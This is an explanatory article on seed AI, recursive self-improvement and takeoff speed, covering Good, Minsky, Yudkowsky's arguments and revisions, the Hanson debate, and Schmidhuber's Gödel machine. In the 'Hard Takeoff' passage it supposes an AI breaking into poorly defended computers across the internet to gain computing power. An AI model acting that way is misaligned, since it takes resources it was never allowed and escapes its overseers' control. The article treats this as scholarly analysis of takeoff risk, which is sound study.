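# Seed AI and Self-Rewriting Engineered Architectures as a Route to Fast Takeoff

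## Self-rewriting programs, engineered minds and takeoff speed

A seed AI is an artificial mind designed from the start to inspect and rewrite its own code. The idea is that each improvement would help it find better ones, until it far exceeded human ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) defined it as an AI designed for self-understanding, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky, who worked at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected this process to be very quick. Other researchers think that a mind with many interlocking parts would improve slowly, however well it could read its own code. Much of their disagreement about speed stems from different views of what a mind consists of and how people, or the mind itself, could change it.

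### Evolution, training and design

Minds, and programs that do some of what minds do, can come from evolution, training or deliberate design. Where a system's abilities are located depends on which of these produced it.

Evolution produced the human brain, whose abilities depend on which neurons connect to which, and how strongly. Genes lay down a rough plan for this wiring, and experience adjusts it. People can study and practice, but they cannot replace a circuit in their own visual cortex with a better one.

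Training produces learned systems, such as the large language models behind today's chatbots. Engineers write a program that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the network's outputs score well on a dataset or set of tasks. The system's abilities are stored in these weights. A model may translate French well although no engineer gave it a rule of French grammar, and finding which weights are responsible is itself a research problem.

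An engineered architecture is a mind whose designers deliberately specified its parts and connections. Its abilities lie in readable code. If a chess program values a knight at three pawns, some line of the program sets that value, and a programmer can change it at once. The statistician I. J. Good saw early that this might affect the pace of research. Good (1962) noted that people could modify programs "in minutes rather than weeks", and expected work on artificial intelligence to expand exponentially over the next eight years or so.

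Designers usually divide a large program into modules, each with its own function and a defined interface to the others. In a robot, for example, a vision module might send a list of nearby objects to a planning module. Engineers can replace the vision module with a better one without changing the planner, as long as the new module sends the same kind of list. An integrated architecture is a system in which many different modules must work together to produce general ability. The more the modules depend on quirks in each other's behavior, the harder it is to change one without changing others.

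Few real systems are purely designed or purely trained. A designed program can contain trained parts, and a language model runs inside ordinary code that supplies its prompts, tools and memory. Systems differ in whether most of their ability lies in the designed parts or the trained ones.

### A ladder of self-change

Programs often change themselves, mostly in ways that are clearly not steps toward superintelligence. A program that plans routes for a delivery company might do this, for example.

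At the lowest level, the program learns a fact, such as that a bridge has closed, and sends the vans another way. This changes its stored data but not its code. At the next level, it tunes a parameter. For example, after comparing its forecasts with the drivers' actual times, it raises its allowance for each stop from four minutes to five.

Next, the program might rewrite a module. Suppose its route-finding routine always sends a van to the nearest remaining stop. The program replaces this with a routine that starts from a rough route and keeps swapping pairs of stops as long as doing so shortens the route. When a program replaces parts of its own code like this, it is self-rewriting. One part of the program, the improver, proposes the new routine, tests it on past deliveries and installs it. So far, the improver's own code is still as the programmers wrote it.

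At the highest level, the program rewrites the improver. It might change the testing procedure to run each candidate routine on the ten hardest delivery days first, so that failures drop out early. This speeds up every later search for improvements, including the next search for a better improver, though it doesn't itself save the vans any time.

Recursive self-improvement means each gain makes the system better at finding the next one, which is why the top rung differs from the others. Suppose the improver finds ten useful changes a month. If its ability stays the same, it will find ten a month after two years, or more likely fewer, since the easy changes tend to be found first. If it instead makes itself 10 percent more productive every month, it will find about 31 a month after one year and about 98 after two.

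The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy used a similar test in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), which says a recursive system "gets better at getting better". Much self-changing software fails this test. For example, some computer viruses rewrite their own code to escape detection but become no more capable. Yampolskiy counted inventing a faster kind of memory as recursive, but not buying more memory, which improves almost any program's performance but not its ability to improve itself.

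The upper rungs can overlap. If the improver uses the same search routine that plans the routes, a better routine also makes a better improver. In a general mind this overlap could be very large, since the reasoning that solves everyday problems might also do the redesigning. Yudkowsky's argument for a fast takeoff relies on that possibility.

Learning can also speed up further learning without changing the learner. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: Seed AI milestones*, a mailing-list reply to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, gave human culture as the example. Knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire, so culture has grown roughly exponentially, although human brains have hardly changed. Yudkowsky called this weak self-improvement and reserved "strong" for processes whose gains raise the intelligence of the improver. He cautioned that a strongly self-improving mind might grow more slowly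 than an exponential at first and faster later, so the history of culture is a poor guide to either stage.

Reaching the top rung doesn't guarantee much either. Yampolskiy gives the example of a supercompiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster, applied to its own code. To use illustrative figures, the first pass might make it 20 percent more efficient and the second 3 percent, with the gains reaching zero after a few more passes. The gains end because the supercompiler gets faster without learning to look for new kinds of optimization, so it eventually runs out of the ones it can find.

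### How fast is a fast takeoff?

Takeoff is the rise of AI from roughly human-level general ability to far beyond it. Roughly speaking, a fast takeoff takes days or months and a slow one takes years or decades, but authors draw the lines in different places and sometimes measure different things. Two people who both predict a slow takeoff may therefore expect quite different futures.

In 2001 Yudkowsky used "hard takeoff" for a rise to superintelligence within days or hours (in one place, weeks or hours), and counted a rise over months or years as slow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a wider scale in 2014. As *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarizes his terms, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades to centuries. A three-week takeoff falls between fast and moderate. Bostrom was interested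 in how much time people would have. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, he thought a slow takeoff would let governments react and let developers test gradually stronger systems, whereas the outcome of a fast one would depend much more on local events.

In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic definition, under which takeoff is slow if economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would therefore involve extraordinary growth by historical standards. This measure can also give a different result from Bostrom's. If AI systems speed up research inside a laboratory before anyone deploys the results, capability could rise sharply while economic output barely changes.

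Other definitions measure takeoff from different starting points. Tom Davidson's report on takeoff speeds for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. Because this period begins well before human-level ability, the definition tends to give a longer takeoff for the same course of events. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models limits on AI development, measures from a system that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every domain. In its model, this takes 18 months if a laboratory puts half its computing power into capability research and 5 percent into safety, a figure taken from the AI Futures Project. That would be a slow takeoff in Yudkowsky's 2001 terms and a moderate one in Bostrom's.

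Takeoffs of the same length can also have differently shaped growth curves. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that much depends on the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the loop in which AI helps to build better AI. Suppose each generation is twice as capable as the last. If every generation takes six months, growth is exponential, which is fast but never vertical. If the first takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the whole infinite series fits inside one year, and the curve goes vertical at the end of it. Ord shows that vertical growth, an explosion in the strict mathematical sense, requires the generation time to shrink rapidly toward zero, so a recursive loop does not always produce it. He also shows that it is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. In a middle case, which he thinks people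 have neglected, growth is faster than exponential but never goes vertical.

### From Good and Minsky to "seed AI"

The classic statement of the idea is Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which many writers date to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". He favored building one, and opened the article by declaring that human survival depends on doing so early.

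Good's argument would work for a machine that builds a successor rather than altering itself, and the machine's mind need not be made of readable code. A long stretch of his article is about cell assemblies, groups of neurons that fire together, and a theory of meaning based on them. But the machine must be good enough at design to surpass its own level, and J. Storrs Hall (2007), in *Self-Improving AI*, pointed out that this ability is not guaranteed. If people can, given time, build an artificial mind equal to their own, that mind could build another of the same level, but it does not follow that either could go on improving without limit.

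The computer scientist Marvin Minsky came closer to the later notion of a seed AI. In a September 1966 statement, reprinted in Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*, he said that a program would need a rudimentary understanding of its own problem-solving and some ability to recognize an improvement before it could improve itself substantially. He saw no inherent reason why a machine could not have both. The programs of the day could only improve programs much simpler than themselves, but once that changed, he expected "a rapid evolutionary process". John von Neumann, in work published posthumously in 1966, had likewise written that machines that build machines produce simpler ones below a critical level of complexity, but that the process can become explosive above it.

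The term "seed AI" is Yudkowsky's and slightly predates the 2001 definition. Yudkowsky (1998), in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI*, announced a half-finished design document that had "The Art of Seed AIs" among its alternative titles. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: AI*, claimed the coinage and described an AI that understands its source code, redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again. It stops when it reaches the limits of its hardware, or when it is clever enough to develop nanotechnology, which would presumably let it build more hardware. Compared with Good, Yudkowsky had moved the loop inside a single program, driven by the program's understanding of its own design.

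### The positions and where they part

No engineered seed AI has reached general ability. The strongest AI systems of December 2026 are learned, and their abilities lie mainly in weights that no one wrote by hand. When Yampolskiy surveyed the field in 2015, he knew of no working software that improved itself recursively, and an older entry on the forum LessWrong likewise describes seed AI as something that several groups were pursuing and none had built. AI systems do, however, help improve AI by doing a growing share of AI research. Yampolskiy calls improvement "indirect" when it passes through human researchers or through several systems working together. This differs from a program redesigning itself, though some of the same questions about speed apply.

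Yudkowsky holds that a designed mind with access to its own code could take off fast. The Gödel machine, a formal design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, is a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will raise its expected reward. The opposing view is that general ability comes from many modules working together, so improving any one of them does little for the whole, and progress is slow. The economist Robin Hanson debated takeoff with Yudkowsky at length. "Foom" in the title of their book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), is slang for a very fast takeoff.

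A middle view is that people design the system, but it then develops through experience. Alan Turing suggested something similar in 1950, when he proposed writing a program to simulate a child's mind, with "rather little mechanism", and then educating it. More recently, according to Yampolskiy, Eric Nivel and Kristinn Thórisson hold that a system must learn to program itself by experiment, because proving each change correct in advance is intractable.

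These positions differ over what limits a mind. If the limit is architecture, one good redesign could improve every ability at once, but if it is knowledge, the system may have to gather facts about the world piece by piece, however good its code. They also differ over whether designed code is easier to improve than a brain or a trained network, since programmers can struggle to understand even large programs they wrote themselves. A program that rewrites its own improver also needs a way to tell whether a new version is better before handing control to it, and it is not obvious that proof or testing can provide one. It is also unclear whether the gains would keep compounding or, like the supercompiler's, run out after a few rounds.

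## The case for a fast takeoff from a designed mind

Yudkowsky's most detailed argument for seed AI starts from a theory of how minds work. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), he described human intelligence as the work of many specialized parts that depend on one another, then asked what would happen if people built a mind with a similar structure and gave it access to its own code. The paper came out as a book chapter in 2007.

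He expected even a crude general AI to need a great deal of machinery, and he blamed many of AI's failures on the search for a single principle, such as logic or parallel processing, that would explain all of intelligence. His argument for speed therefore has to hold for a mind with many interlocking parts, the kind his opponents expect to improve slowly.

### What evolution left undone

The argument begins with a weakness of natural selection. A genetic change normally spreads only if it is useful as soon as it appears. Suppose two changes would help together, but either one alone does harm. A programmer can make both in an afternoon, but natural selection will almost never produce both, since the first change tends to die out before the second appears.

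Yudkowsky gave the genetic code as an example. Cells read DNA in three-letter units called codons, each of which either stands for an amino acid, one of the building blocks of proteins, or marks the end of a protein. There are 64 codons but only 20 standard amino acids, so many codons are duplicates. If one of the duplicates stood for a new amino acid, cells could make a wider range of proteins. But genes throughout the organism already use that codon with its old meaning, and changing it would wreck nearly all of them unless millions of other changes occurred at the same time. A few organisms do read some codons differently, so such a change is possible, but it is very difficult.

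Programmers often refactor awkward code, reorganizing it without changing what it does. Yudkowsky wrote that evolution "never refactors its code", and he inferred that the brain contains a huge number of small optimizations on top of a very old plan. Deliberate reasoning arrived last, and by his dates modern humans have existed for only 50,000 to 100,000 years, so older systems such as memory and vision have had little time to adapt to it. A designer who reworked those systems to support reasoning might find large gains that evolution missed.

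A designed AI could also begin with a crude version of every necessary part, already working together, whereas our ancestors had elaborate special-purpose brains long before they had general intelligence. Yudkowsky pictured this starting point as "a complete but imbecilic mind". Whatever intelligence it had could then help build the rest, which he called a mind "built in its own presence". Nothing like this happened in our own history, because no animal ever used its intelligence to redesign its brain.

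At first, a seed AI would help only slightly with improving itself. A weak AI can understand only small pieces of any complicated system, including itself. Its programmers would have to give it one small component at a time with a clear measure of success, such as how quickly a memory routine finds the right item. Even this could be useful, since computers don't get bored with fiddly work as people do.

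### Advantages that bear on speed

Several of the advantages that Yudkowsky listed for artificial minds affect how quickly they could improve. One is access to their own internals. People can think about their thoughts, but they can't observe how their brains form memories or direct attention, and they can't edit the neurons responsible. An AI could record which reasoning routines it used on each problem, see how well they worked, and change them.

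Another is a sense for code. In a brain, a sensory modality is the machinery that turns raw input into something meaningful, as the visual cortex turns patches of light into objects. Human programmers have no such machinery for programs, and Yudkowsky compared them to a painter with no visual cortex, who has to work out a picture one pixel at a time. He proposed giving a seed AI a "codic" modality, which would let it perceive the structure of a program much as we perceive a chair. It might then program better than people while being less intelligent overall, which means serious self-improvement could start well below the human level. Language models have since learned to write code by training on large amounts of it, so machine skill at programming evidently doesn't require a purpose-built sense, though a mind that had one might still be better.

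Another argument is raw speed. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a chip can carry out billions of sequential steps in that time. An AI would have to use some of that speed to imitate the brain's parallel processing, but Yudkowsky thought its routine reasoning could still run orders of magnitude faster than ours.

Computer hardware also improves much faster than brains evolve. Relative to other primates, the human prefrontal cortex became about six times larger over five million years. Computing power per dollar was doubling every 18 months at the time, a rate that produces a sixfold increase in 3.9 years. A project with an impressive result might also attract enough money to buy hundreds of times more computing power at once. Yudkowsky thought that one large mind would gain more from extra hardware than a group of small ones would. He wrote that six people have a fair advantage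 over one person, but one person has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees.

He qualified this argument. A program's speed and its ability to repeat a task without tiring belong to its lowest level, and a real AI would think many levels above that, so it wouldn't necessarily inherit them. He also thought that the brain had far more computing power than any supercomputer of 2002, and that evolution had put more design work into the brain's lower levels than a programming team could match.

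### How the improver takes over

In Yudkowsky's terms, human culture is weakly self-improving, because knowledge accumulates while the brain stays much the same. He put human evolution in the same class, because natural selection changed the gene pool without getting better at it. A seed AI would be strongly self-improving, because it would change its own code, and those changes could make it more intelligent.

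The change from one to the other would be gradual. Suppose the AI rewrites its memory routine, and the programmers later give it a better planner. The AI can now use that planner to rewrite its memory routine again. The programmers' improvement has led to another by the AI, which could not have happened while the memory routine was entirely the programmers' work. Yudkowsky called this process, in which an AI becomes the cause of its own parts, self-encapsulation. If the AI has taken over only a few small components, the secondary gains will be small and will probably stop after one round, but they spread further as it takes over more of itself.

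He laid out the stages, which he called epochs, on separate scales, three of which deal with self-improvement. The lowest stage on each of those three is an optimizing compiler, an ordinary tool that translates code into machine instructions and makes it run faster.

| Epoch | What the AI understands of its code | What its self-improvements lead to | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | It can speed up code without changing the algorithm. | Fixed routines find all the gains they can, then stop. | Programmers do it all, with the AI as an ordinary tool. |
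| Second | It can swap one algorithm for another with the same purpose. | Each further gain costs exponentially more computing power. | Programmers do nearly all of it, and the AI improves a handful of components. |
| Third | It can connect simple measures of usefulness to particular algorithms, so it can invent and test new ones. | It usually has small gains in view, but only the programmers' changes open up new kinds. | The AI does a significant share, but the programmers supply almost all the creativity. |
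| Fourth | It can trace intelligence as a whole down to its source code and add something new. | Some gains make it smart enough to see new kinds of improvement. | Both make the same kinds of improvement, but the programmers make more or better ones. |

An AI could be in different epochs on different scales. For example, it might do much of the programming work without making itself any more creative.

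The scales stop just before the AI catches up with its programmers. Yudkowsky thought it was obvious that the AI would next contribute as much as they do, and then more. At some later point, self-improvement would become open-ended. By the time the AI had used up the improvements it could see, it would be smart enough to see the next set, and it would no longer need human help. He compared this to a ladder on which the AI must be able to see enough opportunities from each rung to reach the next.

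The paper makes cautious claims about the early stages of self-improvement. Yudkowsky wrote that self-improvement is "not a cheap way to achieve AI", because a program with no real intelligence would stay in the first epoch forever. Programmers would dominate for a long time, and early growth might not be exponential. He also admitted that he had no idea where open-ended improvement would begin or how fast it would proceed afterwards.

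He was more confident that AI would not stay at the human level for long. Humans are the first species clever enough to study its own evolution, so there is no reason to think we sit at a natural limit. An AI would stop at our level only if every route to further progress closed at exactly that point. This is a good argument against a permanent plateau, but much weaker support for a fast takeoff, because an AI that improved steadily over thirty years would also pass through the human range.

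Yudkowsky argued separately that a human-level AI could take over its own development. If people can program an AI up to their own level, it would be odd if that AI could never learn to do the same programming. But this only supports the idea that the AI could continue the work at roughly its makers' pace. It doesn't rule out Hall's possibility that human intelligence falls just short of the level at which a mind can improve itself without limit. To argue for a fast takeoff, Yudkowsky also needed his claims about speed, hardware and recursion.

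### Flatline or explosion

By late 2008, in posts written during his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky was making the stronger prediction that AI would far surpass everything around it within weeks or hours. The posts describe several ways steady effort can produce sudden progress.

In a cascade, one development opens the way to others of a different kind. Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* uses farming as an example of how this can speed up history without people having to become cleverer. Farming kept people in one place, which led to regular trade, then to records of debts, and then to writing. It also produced enough surplus food for some people to specialize.

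A cycle is a process whose output becomes its own input. The example here was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built under a Chicago sports ground in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of them split other atoms. The average number of further splits that each split causes is called *k*, and if it is below 1, the reaction dies out. Fermi calculated that *k* would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of the pile. With the 57th in place and the control rod far enough out, *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. In an almost identical pile with a *k* of 0.9994, every chain of splits would eventually have died out.

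Yudkowsky suggested asking what the equivalent of *k* would be for a self-improving AI. He called the comparison inexact because uranium atoms all split in the same way, whereas a programmer who has already made a line of code faster has to think of something new to improve it again.

Insight makes that search easier. An insight, in his sense, is knowledge that reduces the work needed to solve a whole range of problems, as calculus did for physics. Natural selection has to try neighboring designs one at a time, but someone who understands why a design works can skip most of them. An AI that gained insight into intelligence itself might skip large numbers of inferior designs.

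Finally, recursion occurs when an AI works on improving its own mind. An AI asked to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories can treat this as an ordinary programming task. If its own memory uses the old algorithm, it can install the new one, and it will then have a better memory for every later task, including its next redesign.

Yudkowsky knew that recursive self-improvement often stalls. His *Recursion Magic* (2008) describes an optimizing compiler that has too little time to try every speedup available to it, so it optimizes its own code to get more done. The first pass makes it 20 percent faster. The extra speed lets it find a few more speedups, which bring the total gain to 24 percent, then 24.8, and the total never exceeds 25. Each gain leads to another only a fifth as large, so *k* is 0.2. Yudkowsky also cites the computer mouse. Its inventor, Douglas Engelbart,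 hoped to build tools that would help people build better tools, but a mouse makes its designer only slightly better at designing the next one. EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that could modify its own rules, also stalled.

Yudkowsky's reason for expecting something different from a general AI was historical. Natural selection had worked on brains at a roughly constant rate, and brains had improved at a steady or slightly increasing pace. Human brains had then worked on knowledge, and technology had grown exponentially or faster. If intelligence began to improve the brain itself, he thought, progress should either die out quickly or explode. A smooth takeoff over years would have to fit through what he called an "extremely narrow soft-takeoff keyhole", with gains becoming harder to find at exactly the rate needed to cancel out the feedback.

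In *Hard Takeoff*, a post from December 2008, Yudkowsky added that a slow process could become a fast one if it suddenly gained more resources. He imagined an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make all its planned changes. The AI then breaks into poorly defended computers across the internet, or finds a legal way to rent far more computing power. He guessed that ten thousand times more computing power might make it only ten times faster. The fifty years of work would then still take five, so the extra hardware alone is not enough for a takeoff in weeks. His argument relied on later improvements to the code, each of which would run on all the new machines and might produce enough further improvements to push *k* above 1.

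He expected the steepest part of the rise to begin when the AI could do AI theory, meaning that it could rewrite the field's standard textbook as well as its own source code. He thought this would probably happen when its architecture was close to the human level, though he said he didn't trust his intuition about the timing.

### From self-editing to speed

A mind that can edit itself won't necessarily improve, or improve quickly. The access helps only if the mind can find good changes. A person given a way to rewire their own neurons today would be safest leaving them alone, because they wouldn't know which changes would help. For a fast takeoff, Yudkowsky has to assume that, over a wide range of ability, each round of improvement is short and makes possible at least one more of similar size.

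The first half of this premise is that *k* stays at or above 1. If *k* is lower, the gains level off, but not always quickly. With *k* at 0.2, the compiler's first gain of 20 percent grows to 25 percent before the process stops. With *k* at 0.9, a first gain eventually grows tenfold, and with *k* at 0.99, a hundredfold. An AI could therefore improve a great deal, perhaps over many years, without ever reaching the point of explosion.

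Even when *k* is above 1, the speed of the process depends on both *k* and how long each generation takes. At a *k* of 1.0006, a nuclear reaction takes about 1,155 generations of splitting atoms to double. Fermi's pile doubled in two minutes because each generation lasted only about a tenth of a second on average. If one generation of software improvement took a month, the same *k* would give a doubling time of 96 years, though real values of *k* for software could be much higher. An AI that thinks very quickly shortens the part of each generation spent thinking, but it may still have to wait for a long experiment to finish or for new hardware to arrive.

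Yudkowsky's main evidence for sustained returns is the evolution of the brain. He argued that if intelligence became much harder to improve as it increased, each step toward modern humans should have taken far longer than the one before, and human intelligence should need something like a hundred times as much computing power as a chimpanzee's. But the later steps didn't take ten times as long as the earlier ones, and the human brain is only about three times the size one would expect for a primate of our build. This is evidence that useful changes were still available to evolution near the human level. However, it comes from a single lineage, and only a lineage that succeeded could be around to study the question. There is also no agreed unit of intelligence for measuring whether progress was steady.

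The evidence may not carry over to a designer either. If evolution left many large gains untouched, an AI might collect them quickly and then find the remaining problems much harder. Yudkowsky answered that there is no reason for the easy gains to run out at the human level rather than far above it. He had replied similarly in 2006 to Eric Baum, who wrote *What Is Thought?*. Baum believed that creating intelligence was NP-hard, which roughly means that no known method is much better than an enormous search. Yudkowsky replied that small improvements don't add up in such a problem, because fixing one part breaks another, yet evolution had plainly made progress through small improvements. He accepted that a self-improving AI might eventually run into problems of this kind, but expected it to make an enormous leap first. That is possible, but we can't infer the size of the leap from the history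 of evolution.

Another difficulty with the keyhole argument is that it treats human speed as a small target among all possible takeoff speeds, when AI development starts at human speed because people design the systems, run the experiments and build the chips. As long as an essential part of the loop depends on people, it can't go much faster than they do. Yudkowsky conceded that mathematics could not predict the path of a takeoff, and made only the qualitative prediction that it would be very fast. Judging a middle course unlikely doesn't require plotting the curve, but it does require some idea of which curves are plausible, and the posts offer little beyond the historical argument to support one. In a comment on his later post *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he noted that a process with weak enough returns slows down once it becomes recursive.

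A designed mind's abilities also have to lie in parts it can understand. Yudkowsky's fourth epoch depends on this, since the AI has to trace its intelligence to particular pieces of source code. If the code is short and already good, and most of the ability lies in billions of learned parameters, being able to rewrite the code helps the AI much less.

### What Yudkowsky revised

Yudkowsky began to qualify the argument well before deep learning became dominant. In his 2006 exchange with Baum, he said that he would no longer call intelligence "complex" unless he could say exactly how, because the word seemed to explain something but didn't. He withdrew the claim that human culture had grown exponentially and said only that its growth had accelerated. He wasn't sure that the evolution of our ancestors' brains had accelerated at all. He also stopped saying that a seed AI is a strongly self-improving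 process, and claimed only that it should be possible to build some minds that are.

Yudkowsky still defended the distinction between weak and strong. Baum couldn't see a real difference between them, because discoveries such as the axiomatic method pass from person to person through language and improve thinking itself. Yudkowsky replied by suggesting that Baum try thinking his neurons into running at 200 million cycles a second instead of 200. Learning a new method, he said, is like pulling levers on a machine that we never built and cannot alter. He also cited Kanzi, a bonobo who learned to communicate with symbols and picked up some human methods, but not enough to go to college. He summed up the principle as "The further down you reach, the more power." These examples show that some powerful changes are out of our reach, but not that an AI would find those changes easy to make, which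 his argument about speed also requires.

The rise of learned systems forced a larger revision. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat one of the world's best Go players. It learned largely by training neural networks and did not redesign itself. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. He wrote that reality "held a more extreme position than I did", because capabilities had shot up even without self-improvement, so he didn't count this as a point for Hanson. That is fair about speed, at least in one game, but it also means that a mind's understanding of its own design mattered less to rapid progress than he had thought.

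In 2022, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger defended the older argument in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* They agreed that seed AI had been one of Yudkowsky's top guesses, and thought it a reasonable one for 2003, when no approach to AI worked very well and it seemed that people would have to understand intelligence to make progress. Anyone who understood it could build a small, clean program and leave it to improve itself. The program didn't have to consist entirely of handwritten rules, but its makers would understand it far better than anyone understands a large neural network. Instead, people found methods that produced a lot of intelligence without much understanding. Soares, who joined the field around 2013, had been slow to accept this himself. In January 2015 he still put the chance that deep learning would go all the way to general AI at 10 to 40 percent.

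They thought the important conclusion had always been that a sufficiently smart AI would quickly leave humans far behind, not that the first general AI would be a seed AI. They still thought recursive self-improvement was a sound argument for this. But they had changed their minds about the order of events, and now thought people might stumble into building very powerful AI before it did much to improve itself. They also took AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, as support. AlphaZero is good evidence that human skill is not an upper limit for AI, but DeepMind's researchers designed its learning algorithm, so it provides little evidence about recursive self-improvement.

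A reviewer of Soares and Bensinger objected that their history was misleading because the Singularity Institute had meant to build a seed AI, not just use the idea to make a point about the distant future. The reviewer cited the institute's website from around 2006 and a 2011 debate in which Yudkowsky jokingly called it the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions". The objection seems right about the institute's plans, but an argument can still be sound if the plan that first accompanied it failed.

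The term "recursive self-improvement" has survived in a broader sense than the original, one that no longer implies a mind that understands its own code, or a fast takeoff. Ord, for example, uses it even where humans do almost all of the work, or where the gains soon fizzle out. In that sense, an AI laboratory whose models help to train their successors already has recursive self-improvement, even if its progress is about to stall.

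Yudkowsky did at least say in 2008 which outcomes would count against him. He thought it more likely that a crude mind would improve itself until its intelligence exploded, or that a carefully planned one would change itself with precision. He considered it less likely but possible that researchers would push an AI smoothly up to average human ability while it had little insight into its own workings. Learned systems have mostly developed this way, through larger networks and better training methods. But he ruled out that researchers would then push such an AI past the cleverest humans and that it would keep improving smoothly, with no explosion, though this might seem the natural continuation.

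## The Gödel machine: rewriting only what can be proved better

A seed AI needs a way to tell whether a change to its own code is an improvement. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a very strict test, under which the machine may rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite will bring it more reward. The paper, which he revised until 2006, describes the machine in enough detail to prove a theorem about the quality of its rewrites.

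Schmidhuber had worked on self-modifying programs since his 1987 diploma thesis. In 1994 he proposed a learner that could change its own learning method. It periodically checked whether its past changes had increased its rate of reward, and it undid the ones that hadn't. This worked well in experiments, but the learner had only statistical evidence for its changes, and nothing guaranteed that they were the best available. Schmidhuber (2020), in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, gave these limitations as his reason for designing the Gödel machine.

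The Gödel machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 found a way to write statements about proofs as statements about whole numbers. A formal system can then contain statements about itself, including one that amounts to "this statement has no proof". Schmidhuber used the same idea to let a program prove theorems about its own code.

### What the machine starts with

A Gödel machine is an ordinary computer that runs for a single lifetime of *T* steps and carries out one basic operation in each step. Its initial software has two parts that run side by side. The initial problem solver takes in inputs from the outside world and sends out actions. It can be any existing method, even a poor one. The proof searcher looks for a better program, which may replace the problem solver, the proof searcher itself or both.

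The machine's goal is a utility function, a formula that assigns a number to each situation. In Schmidhuber's standard version, the number is the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

u(s, Env) = E( r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T), given s and Env )

Here *s* is everything in the machine's memory at the present step *t*, *Env* is the state of the outside world, and *r*(*t*) is the reward that arrives at step *t*. *E* stands for expected value, an average over the ways the world might behave, weighted by their likelihood. The formula accounts for the time spent searching for proofs, because the machine can't use those steps to earn reward. A designer could choose a different goal, such as the best result in the worst case, as long as a formula can express it.

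To prove anything about its future reward, the machine needs axioms, which are premises it accepts without proof. Its proof searcher contains six groups of them, shown here with examples for a machine that earns a point for each list of numbers it sorts.

| Axioms | What they describe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each operation changes the memory | Comparing two numbers takes one step and changes neither. |
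| Reward | What operations cost and which inputs count as reward | A signal that a list is in order adds 1 to the total. |
| Environment | What the designers know about future inputs | New lists keep arriving until step *T*. |
| Uncertainty and strings | The ordinary rules of arithmetic, probability and symbol handling | The probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 1. |
| Initial state | What the memory holds at the start, including the program itself | The sorting routine begins at a certain address with a certain instruction. |
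| Utility | The goal | The machine should maximize its expected total reward up to step *T*. |

The initial-state axioms require the program to contain a full description of itself. Programmers can write this description with the same technique they use to make a program print its own code, which avoids an endless series of descriptions inside descriptions.

The environment axioms don't have to describe the world exactly. They might predict every input in a very simple setting, or state only that some unknown computer program produces the inputs. When people doubted that formal proof made sense in an uncertain world, Schmidhuber replied that a theorem can be about probabilities and expected values. Researchers routinely prove such theorems about learning algorithms in random environments.

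### How the search for a proof works

A Gödel machine looks for proofs by trying out short programs, called proof techniques, that write them. This can be much faster than going through all possible proofs from the shortest up, because a short program can write a very long proof, for example by repeating the same argument for each of a million memory cells. A proof technique can read any part of the machine's memory, including the code of the proof searcher that is running it.

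Each technique tries to do two things. It writes a candidate program into a variable called *switchprog*, and it builds a proof that the machine should hand control to that program. It has six special instructions for this:

- *get-axiom* adds one of the axioms to the proof.
- *apply-rule* applies a rule of logic to two earlier lines and adds the result. If the rule doesn't fit those lines, the machine stops the technique.
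- *delete-theorem* removes a line to free up memory.
- *set-switchprog* copies a piece of the technique's working memory into *switchprog*.
- *state2theorem* reads part of the machine's current memory and adds what it finds as a theorem.
- *check* tests whether the proof has reached its goal and, if it has, triggers the switch.

A proof technique can add a line only if the line is an axiom, an observation or a valid consequence of earlier lines, so the machine never has to check a finished proof for mistakes.

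The *state2theorem* instruction lets the machine use facts that it would struggle to deduce. Sometimes the quickest way to learn what a program outputs is to run it, and inputs from the outside world may not be deducible at all. Each observation needs a time label because the memory changes constantly. Reading the memory also takes time, so in one of Schmidhuber's examples, a technique that calls the instruction at step 7,770,000 gets back a theorem about the memory at step 7,775,555.

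The goal of the whole search is a line called a target theorem, which compares two possible futures from some time *t*₁:

u(state at t₁ with switchbit = 1) > u(state at t₁ with switchbit = 0)

The *switchbit* is a bit of memory that starts at 0. If it is 1, the machine hands control to *switchprog*; otherwise, the old program keeps working and searching for proofs. A target theorem therefore means that switching now has a higher expected utility than continuing with the old program.

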